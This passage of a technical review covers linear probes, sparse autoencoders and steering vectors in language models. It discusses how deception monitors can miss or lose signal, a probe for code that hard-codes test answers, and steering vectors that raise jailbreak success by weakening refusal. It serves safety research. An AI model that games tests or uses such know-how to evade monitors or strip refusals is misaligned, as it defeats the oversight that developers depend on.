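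In Llama, ordinary testing on new data would have revealed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues trained on 80% of the people and tested on the rest, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Overfitting alone would produce a jump of about the size seen in the unpenalised probe, given a least-squares fit with 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 examples.

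In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe still predicted unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but interventions along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. A probe can therefore generalise well from a direction that the model hardly uses.

In the small transformer, an extreme case, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. That variance may be little more than rounding error, and even a tiny penalty would suppress the probe's weight on that direction.

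The tests also disadvantage low-variance directions. An interchange moves the activation along a direction by the difference between two people's coordinates, which is usually small if the variance is small. In Llama, a typical interchange along the ridge probe's direction is about 13 times larger than one along the unpenalised probe's. The results show that the unpenalised direction contributes little within its normal range, but moving the activation equally far along both directions might have given a different result.

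Emneby and colleagues' theory shows that low-variance noise pulls an unpenalised probe towards itself, regardless of which directions the model uses. They state explicitly that the theory does not identify where the real signal lies. The better directions had higher variance in two models, but this is an empirical finding that does not follow from the formula.

The best direction was also far from PC1, the direction with the most variance. In Llama, the variance along PC1 was 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge probe, which put little weight on PC1. The best ridge penalty for Llama was 10,000 for 8,000 prompts, so it added only 1.25 to each component's variance. That is enough to suppress components with very low variance, but it makes practically no difference to the weight on PC1.

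Much larger penalties made the Llama probe worse again, probably because a component's chance covariance with birth year grows with its standard deviation. With 8,000 prompts, PC1's chance covariance would be about 1.8, while a direction with a variance of 3.8 would have a covariance of at most 2.0 even if it predicted birth year perfectly. Without division by the variance, noise in PC1 can therefore be about as large as the real signal. Mean-difference directions have the same weakness, and massive activations make it worse.

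### Reading a label and changing it

Chance isn't the only reason that a good probe can be a poor steering direction. Haufe and colleagues show that the two would differ even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a sensor on the scalp records a brain signal s together with interference d from the heartbeat, and another sensor records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights for reading it are (1, −1). The second sensor contains none of the signal, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the first sensor's because it cancels the heartbeat. When the signal rises by one unit, however, the readings change by (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter, which is a direction for reading a quantity, and (1, 0) a pattern, which is the direction in which the data move when the quantity changes.

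If these were two coordinates of a language model's activation, steering along (1, −1) would raise the signal but also lower the second coordinate, which real changes in the signal never do. Ablating the direction (1, −1) would leave both coordinates equal to d + s/2, so half the signal would remain. Ablating (1, 0) instead would leave only the heartbeat.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a concept varies independently of everything else in the data, removing its pattern leaves no linear trace of the concept, while removing its filter usually leaves a trace that another probe can detect.

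For two classes, the pattern is the difference between the class means. More generally, multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix gives its pattern, up to scale. This undoes the division by variance in the least-squares formula. It works less well for a heavily penalised probe. Such a probe already points along the mean difference, so multiplying it by the covariance matrix tilts it towards the highest-variance components.

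Haufe and colleagues also warn that a penalty doesn't by itself make a filter's weights interpretable. This fits Emneby and colleagues' results, since they chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, and both weaker and stronger penalties did worse in Llama.

Fel and colleagues relate probes, mean differences and PCA to one another in terms of variance. Take a balanced dataset with labels +1 and −1. Along a unit direction v, let G be the gap between the class means and V the variance. The squared correlation with the label is then

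R² = G² / 4V

and multiplying both sides by V gives R²V = G²/4. The gap is largest along the mean difference. So an unpenalised probe maximises R², PCA maximises V, and the mean difference maximises their product. In this sense, the mean difference already gives variance as much importance as prediction.

They tested directions across this range by training an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds when each kind always appeared against a matching background. In each run, they used a different direction to represent the background and penalised the classifier for relying on it. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Accuracy was only 61% to 63% with the unpenalised probe's direction. It was highest with the mean difference and directions that gave variance somewhat more importance, and fell as the direction turned towards PC1.

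Language models show a similar difference between detection and steering. In three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Sadeghi and Becker varied the ridge penalty to move from Fisher's discriminant towards the mean difference. For each direction, they measured how well it detected true answers or positive reviews and how strongly it steered the model towards them. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could appear to steer better only because it disturbed the model more.

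The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction matched those used for steering. The difference between reading and steering was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a question.

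### What this means for deception monitors

A deception monitor only has to detect deception, so a low-variance direction that reliably separates deceptive from honest answers can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. A strong regularization penalty might discard that direction. When choosing the penalty for a monitor, accuracy on realistic new cases is a better guide than the size of a steering effect.

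A filter depends on everything that varied in its training data, because it works partly by cancelling that variation. If the second sensor in Haufe and colleagues' example later picked up the heartbeat at half strength, subtracting its reading from the first sensor's would give s + d/2, which still contains half the interference. A similar change may occur when a monitor trained on role-play is used on financial reports, and this could contribute to the poor transfer that Yoo and Skapars found.

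If a monitor relies on a direction that the model doesn't use, later training could also change or erase that direction without making the model any less deceptive. The monitor would then stop working with no visible change in the model's behaviour. This risk follows from the direction having no effect on the output, but neither Yoo and Skapars nor Emneby and colleagues tested it.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, how well a probe generalized depended on the kinds of deception in its training data. Probes trained on one kind of factual or ethical truth usually worked on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one, so a general direction existed even though training on a single kind of truth had not found it.

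That general direction was useful for detection, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved that preference. A developer might reasonably use the general direction to flag possible lies, but would need a different one to make the model's answers more truthful.

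## What reconstruction scores miss in sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and mean differences, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled examples, so researchers can use them to look for behaviour that nobody has thought to label. But SAEs learn by reducing squared reconstruction error, which gives little weight to directions with little variance.

### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation x into m feature values, and a decoder, which multiplies each value by its feature's direction and adds up the results. Usually m is much larger than the activation's dimension d. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general form as

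f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, b and c are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most of the feature values to zero. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

where S is a cost that keeps the number of active features small. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero and S is a constant λ times the sum of the feature values. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest values at each token and needs no separate cost.

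Suppose the dictionary, the full set of learned features, lacks a feature that the model represents along a direction v. Whenever that feature occurs with strength a, the reconstruction is off by a along v, which adds a² to the squared error. If the feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, omitting it adds about pa² to the mean squared error. For a rare feature, this nearly equals the variance it contributes, p(1 − p)a².

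Suppose a formatting feature occurs on 10% of tokens with strength 10, and a deception feature occurs on 0.1% of tokens with strength 3. Leaving out the formatting feature adds 10 to the average squared error per token, while leaving out the deception feature adds 0.009. If the autoencoder has room for only one of them, learning the formatting feature reduces the error about 1,100 times more, regardless of which feature affects the model's behaviour more.

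ReLU SAEs also drop features weaker than a threshold. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the best value z for a feature of strength a minimises (a − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This gives z = a − λ/2, or zero when a is below λ/2. The reconstruction therefore understates features above the threshold by λ/2 and omits any feature that is always weaker than λ/2, even if it is common.

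An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that produced them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with some much more frequent than others. Two common SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered up to 43%.

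SAEs can also devote far too many features to a high-variance direction. In a test by Braun and colleagues that the same survey describes, an SAE used 593 features for the highest-variance direction at one site in a model, while an SAE trained on output effects used two. Changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first token.

### How PC1 hides the rest of the error

Massive activations give PC1 most of the variance in the middle layers of many models, which makes reconstruction scores look much better than they should. Squared error adds up across perpendicular directions, so if w is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into

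FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 96.85%, so the factor 1/(1 − w) is about 32. An SAE that leaves 0.443% of the total variance unexplained therefore misses 14.1% of the content variance, which is also what Delisle and Tan measured directly. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model they tested.

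| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, the usual measure of quality and the highest figure in the table, while the Gemma-2-9B SAEs explain the least. But the Qwen SAEs do worst on content variance, where their error is 1.5 times that of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs.

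These SAEs are small, with four features per dimension and at most 64 active at a time, and they were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger ones would probably miss less. But the factor 1/(1 − w) applies to an SAE of any size that reconstructs PC1 well. The SAEs also did much better than PCA, which missed 36% of GPT-2's content variance even when Delisle and Tan chose the 64 largest principal components outside PC1 separately for each token.

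Content variance is a better score, but it still weights directions by their variance, so an SAE could lose a low-variance deception direction while barely lowering its score.

### Important features that change from run to run

Researchers often look for the features that matter most by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Massive activations distort this measure, as they do variance explained, even though it is based on the model's output.

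Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other run. If the 50 most important features reflected something real in the model, they should be shared more often than the rest.

| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, trained without PC1 |
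| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be PC1's direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. To rebuild an activation av, an SAE can use one feature along v, or it can use two slanted features,

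v cos θ + u sin θ and v cos θ − u sin θ

each with the value a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel and the reconstruction is perfect. Since any u will do, each run can end up with different features.

Deleting one of the two features breaks the cancellation. If a is 1,000 and θ is 60°, each feature has a value of 1,000, and deleting one leaves an error of 500 along v and 866 along u. The model's predictions may get much worse even if the deleted feature stood for nothing the model uses. Delisle and Tan confirmed that this happens in trained SAEs. They removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact, and this still caused 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

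Only about 1% of the active features are slanted in this way. A penalty on feature values discourages them, because two slanted features need a total value of a/cos θ, whereas one aligned feature needs only a. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed the reconstruction error. But 73% of those top features still lay partly along PC1, so the ranking was now repeatable but still did not mainly reflect content.

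Reconstruction error does not reveal this instability. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with limited training, the error can appear to have settled while features from different runs are barely more similar to one another than random directions are.

### Training without PC1

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. The model keeps the massive activations it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

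With PC1 removed, the top 50 features recur in most runs, as the table shows. In Qwen, the unexplained content variance also fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the damage from replacing activations with reconstructions fell by 44%. A standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1 at tokens with massive activations, so removing PC1 frees them for content. Unexplained content variance fell much less in the other models, by a relative 4.9% in Llama and 0.8% to 2.2% in the rest.

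For an existing SAE, leaving features that lie partly along PC1 out of the ranking is enough. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features and raised sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

To test whether the corrected rankings find features that control behaviour, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With SAEs trained without PC1, it worked in 7% of cases in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time with either kind of SAE. The correction helps, but in GPT-2 and Qwen the top features still give little control over a simple grammatical choice.

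The problem is weaker where PC1 holds less of the variance. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features are shared without any correction. Many public SAEs also avoid most of the problem because their developers rescale activations or leave out special tokens. In three public collections, for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2, the typical content error is 2% to 5% larger than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection, the typical content error is about twice the total error.

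Qwen-Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, shows how much the choice of test tokens matters. Its developers removed activations of extreme length before training. On all tokens, one of its SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B explains 85% of the variance, but its error outside PC1 is almost 16 times the content variance, far worse than always returning the mean. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which the SAE reconstructs worst, lowers the variance explained to 72% but brings the content error down to a normal level.

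### What lies in the error

SAE reconstruction error does not appear to be random noise, which might be lost with little harm. Engels and colleagues recount an early sign of this from 2024, when Gurnee replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and found that the swap harmed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same length did. In GPT-2's residual stream, the reconstructions moved the predicted distribution roughly two to four and a half times as far as the random errors did.

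Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found that this gap disappears when SAE errors are compared with errors that point along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors are therefore no more harmful than ordinary differences between activations, but those differences do more harm than random errors of equal length, even though both get the same score under squared error.

Engels and colleagues then tested how much of the error can be predicted from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and ignored the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations at the start can't explain the results. A linear map from the activation to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variation, averaged over coordinates. Another linear model explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

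Features that an SAE never learned would make part of its reconstruction error linearly predictable from the activation x. If the model represents such a feature along v, the error contains (vᵀx)v, which is a linear function of x. Consistent with this, the predictable part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider and learn more features. But an SAE limited to a few active features also can't reconstruct structure that is present at nearly every token, and the resulting error would be predictable too. A predictable error could therefore come from missing safety-relevant features, but it doesn't show that the SAE missed any.

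The unpredictable part of the reconstruction error stays about the same size as SAEs grow, if the number of active features is fixed. SAEs trained on this part produced less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features. Both parts harm the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues report that it levels off at about 19% of variance unexplained as the SAEs get wider. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes Engels and colleagues tested.

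### A deception probe that reads mostly the error

With a linear probe, it is possible to measure how much of a particular signal an SAE keeps. If the probe has weights w and the SAE's error is e = x − x̂, the probe's score splits exactly into two parts:

wᵀx = wᵀx̂ + wᵀe

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and its error each contribute to the score of a published deception probe on Qwen3-8B. The probe separates code that solves a programming task from code that passes the visible tests only because the answers are written into it. Its margin, the size of its score, was 3.84 on the original activations. The reconstruction supplied 1.00 of this and the error supplied the other 2.84, or 74%.

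The loss made experiments with SAE features misleading. Deleting 50 features chosen to account for the probe's score flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activations. Someone who looked only at the reconstruction would conclude that these features explain how the probe works.

The SAE came from Qwen-Scope. Delisle and Tan found that two Qwen-Scope SAEs at the nearby layer 18 left 28% and 33% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens. If the layer 20 SAE is about as accurate, its error held roughly 30% of the variance but almost three quarters of the probe's margin. The comparison is loose because Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia text and the base version of the model, and the error could be larger on unusual code.

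The 74% may also reflect the probe as much as the SAE. A probe trained with a weak ridge penalty puts large weights on low-variance directions, which an SAE can drop with little effect on its reconstruction score. The model itself may not use those directions. Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether the signal left in the SAE's error affects the code the model writes.

They treat this result as a boundary case. Their main experiment, which used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively, was more favourable to SAEs. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting 16 of the SAE's 16,384 features, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the output, changed 12.1%. The SAE had therefore captured much of the direction's effect on the answers, although its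 reconstruction error was 21%. A developer who wants to study a safety probe through an SAE can first use a few labelled examples to check how the probe's signal divides between the SAE's features and its reconstruction error.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Some researchers hoped that safety monitors built on SAE features would work better than those built on raw activations. A probe that uses a few meaningful features might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on new kinds of input.

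Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in 2025 by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The hardest test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that probes trained on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

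In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in four conditions that might favour them: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, ordinary logistic regression did better on average in each condition, though SAE probes won on some datasets. SAEs also seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

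Information lost in the reconstruction error could explain part of the gap. If so, the size of the gap should depend on the label. Delisle and Tan's probes for sentiment, emotion and news topic reached average accuracies of 78% to 84% with 100 SAE features, compared with 79% to 86% on full activations. These labels describe common properties of text, which training encourages an SAE to learn. The gap was much larger for a model trained on chess games, where the right answers are known exactly. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single features identified properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98.

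SAE probes can also fail when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose one feature represents deception in general and another represents deception about money, so the second never occurs without the first. An SAE can keep them separate, so that both are active when the model lies about money. Or it can add the general direction to the specific feature and leave the general feature inactive in those cases. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. A monitor that uses only the general feature would then miss every lie about money.

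Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, call this absorption and found a real example in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. Deleting the feature for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, so that feature also carried the information about the word's first letter.

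In defense of SAE probes, a commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objects to using the same layer for every task, because a concept might have a few clean features at one layer and not at another. Using a fixed layer would then hurt a probe limited to a few SAE features more than a probe that can use the whole activation. The objection is reasonable, and trying several layers would address it.

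Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in a report on detecting personal data that earlier tests may have underestimated how well SAE probes work in real-world use, because they mostly used clean labels and similar training and test data. This criticism applies less to these two studies, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes with wrong labels and shifted data, and DeepMind tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

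The strongest case for SAEs is discovering features, because ordinary probes need labels. Another argument in the same discussion is that probing results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only for this purpose. But a missing feature is hardest to notice during discovery, because a researcher without labels can't compare the SAE with a linear probe to find out that a rare behaviour has no feature.

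### Whitening the activations first

If high-variance directions dominate training, an obvious response is to whiten the activations, giving every direction the same variance, before training the SAE. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over all the paper's settings.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
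| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probe accuracy with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Changing one class without others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening lowered explained variance by about 5% and raised probe accuracy by about 7% in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the SAEs with worse reconstruction scores had features that were easier to use. The last two measures are based on what a probe can still detect after features are deleted. Whitening improved these only for the ReLU SAEs, and the small differences for TopK are not statistically significant.

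The large gains for ReLU deserve caution. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which Chanin recommends against using either deletion measure, partly because scores can fall as an SAE trains longer. The probe result is more reliable, but it doesn't show that whitened SAEs learn truer features, because in another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with severely restricted training (for example, with feature directions frozen at random values) scored 0.69 on one-feature probing, nearly as high as the 0.72 of fully trained SAEs.

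Sarawatula and Klindt feed their SAEs whitened activations but undo the whitening before computing the squared error. The error therefore still weights each direction by its original variance, so the benefits of whitening must come from easier training and from applying the sparsity limit in the whitened space.

Delisle and Tan also tried whitening. In Qwen, it cut the content error by 39.4%, slightly more than removing PC1 did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. A developer who chose between these SAEs by total variance explained would reject the one that keeps more of the content. Whitening reduced the content error by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and slightly increased it in Gemma-2-2B.

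The Qwen result provides little evidence about the effect of giving every direction equal weight. To avoid magnifying noise, Delisle and Tan added a constant to every variance before dividing by it. The constant was 0.01% of PC1's variance, which in Qwen is about 300 times the variance of the average direction outside PC1. For most directions the constant is much larger than the variance itself, so they all get nearly the same rescaling, and low-variance directions stay small relative to the others. The procedure mainly shrank PC1, which may be why it worked about as well as removing PC1 altogether.

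Full whitening would weight all directions equally, including those that contain only noise, and Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that their SAEs already use some of their capacity on noise. Whitening would also do little to help an SAE capture rare behaviour. It divides a feature's strength, a, by the spread along its direction, σ, so leaving out a feature that is active a fraction p of the time adds about pa²/σ² to the error, which is still small if p is tiny. Including more deceptive text in the SAE's training data would raise p, and therefore the error from missing the feature, but only for kinds of deception that the developer already knows to include.

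## Small parts of steering vectors that change safety behaviour

A steering vector's squared length can be divided among perpendicular directions, as variance can. A component that makes up a small share of the squared length can cause most of the vector's effect on a given behaviour. This may be why vectors built for unrelated purposes can weaken a model's refusals.

### How a steering vector's length divides

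In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) build steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about a trait such as sycophancy. They run the model on each question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the trait and once with the letter that doesn't. They subtract the second run's activation at the answer letter from the first run's, then average these differences to get the steering vector v. To steer the model, they add m·v to the activations at one layer. The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes the model away from the trait.

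Take any d perpendicular unit directions in the activation space, and let vᵢ be the coordinate of v on the i-th. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v‖² = v₁² + … + v_d²

A direction's share of a steering vector's squared length is the square of the cosine between them. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the refusal direction, its component along that direction makes up 4% of its squared length.

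The effect divides differently. If an output y, such as the log-odds of refusal, depends linearly on the activation with slopes gᵢ, steering changes it by

Δy = m(g₁v₁ + … + g_d v_d)

Suppose v has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the refusal direction. Its refusal part then has length 2 and the rest has length 9.8. If y rises by 3 per unit along the refusal part and by 0.05 per unit along the rest, then when m is 1 the refusal part adds 6 to y and the rest adds 0.49. The refusal part therefore produces 92% of the change in y, although it makes up only 4% of v's squared length.

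The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel, which contributions to variance never do.

### Trait vectors that change refusal

Li and colleagues steered six chat models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families along vectors for nine traits, none directly about refusing. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, on plain requests and under two simple jailbreaks.

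On plain requests, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. Under the jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also increased refusals, including refusals of harmless requests.

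A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide to its effect on attack success. Li and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured overlap as its cosine with each steering vector. Under one jailbreak, the correlation between overlap and effect was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relation. Under the other jailbreak, the correlation was between −0.80 and −0.99 in all six. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern held in 11 of the 12 cases.

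Small overlaps with the refusal direction are associated with large changes in attack success. In Qwen2.5-32B under the first jailbreak, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction, which has 1% of its squared length along that direction, lowers attack success by about 19 points at m = 1. Dividing the average change in attack success by the line's slope suggests that the typical cosine in this model was below 0.1.

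To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the refusal part from each vector before steering. This shrank the average change in attack success by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. So in the larger models, the refusal part accounts for only about a fifth of the effect, even though the cosine accounts for most of the differences between vectors.

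Vectors that overlap with the measured refusal direction probably also overlap with other directions that affect refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five-dimensional steering subspaces did not capture all of refusal in general contexts. Li and colleagues add that later layers may recreate the refusal part after it is removed.

### Learning which part to remove

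Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a separate direction to remove from each steering vector. Their method, CAST, looks for the direction whose removal makes the steered model most likely to refuse harmful requests. Removing it must keep the model's answers on prompts about the trait close to those under the original vector, and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. CAST then rescales the remaining vector to the original vector's length.

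They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on plain requests and six jailbreaks, three of which they hadn't used in training. The table gives average attack success at m = 1, with the figure for the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
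| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The corrected vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, with averages of 105%, 88% and 113% of the original in the three models. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

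Li and Kasneci write that attack success stays within five points of the unsteered level at every strength they tested, but that figure is an average over the three traits. In Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector at m = 1.5 still raised attack success by up to 12.5 points. This is much less than the original vector's increase of up to 51.7 points.

The removed part may not have been small, even if the effect was preserved. If it made up a fifth of the vector's squared length, rescaling the rest to the original length would make every remaining component about 12% larger. That alone could explain a figure such as 113%.

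The removed part may not have been harmful, either. Suppose a steering vector is 10 units along e, the direction of its intended effect, and f is a perpendicular direction that increases refusal. Removing the vector's component along 0.2e − 0.98f leaves about 9.6e + 1.96f. This removes only 4% of the squared length but adds a push towards refusal that the original vector didn't have.

Something like this could help explain why attack success fell below the unsteered level in both Qwen models. It can't fully explain it, because the corrected vectors lowered average attack success in these models whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them. If the vectors simply pushed the models towards refusal when applied in one direction, applying them in the other direction should have raised attack success.

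Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions at once. On Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector, removing two lowered attack success slightly more than removing one, but the intended effect fell by more than half. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one.

In principle, the number of directions removed shouldn't matter. The part of a given steering vector that lies in the removed subspace points in a single direction, so removing that direction alone gives exactly the same result. The differences must therefore come from how training went. This also means that one direction per vector can be enough even if refusal depends on many.

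However, the direction to remove differs from vector to vector. The directions learned for the three traits had pairwise cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of these directions from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, steering with that vector raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. Removing a direction learned for that vector instead brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

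Even a vector meant to shorten answers raised attack success in this model by an average of 8.0 points. A vector's meaning doesn't guarantee that it is safe, so developers who steer a deployed model should test whether the model still refuses harmful requests with the vector applied.

### Splitting a vector into consistent parts

Some steering vectors also contain parts that work against the vector's intended effect. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, compared activations from unsafe and safe answers at two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each token's activation in the unsafe set with a similar one from the safe set and took the difference. They then trained an SAE with only 16 feature directions on these differences.

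A language model described what each direction did when used for steering, and other language models helped filter out unclear or redundant directions. The remaining directions included ones related to explosives, cyberattacks and emotional manipulation. In all four cases, the SAE also found a direction that made the steered model call the request illegal or withhold the details.

Such parts may cancel out much of the rest of the "unsafe" vector, which would explain why steering with the whole vector had so little effect. In three of the four cases, harmful compliance was no higher than without steering. Removing one rejecting part raised harmful compliance from 0.06 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the earlier Qwen layer, and by 0.07 or less in the other three cases. The rejecting part clearly mattered in that layer, but cancellation explains much less in the other cases.

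To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered answers to 128 general instructions, had a language model name the main concept steering added to each, and scored how similar these concepts were. With vectors for medical text, the mean difference scored between 0.14 and 0.21, while the separate parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Some of this gap exists because filtering removes unclear directions.

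Ranking directions by size works reasonably well here. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by their share of the total squared length of the differences. After the same filtering, its top 16 directions were about as consistent as the SAE's and scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

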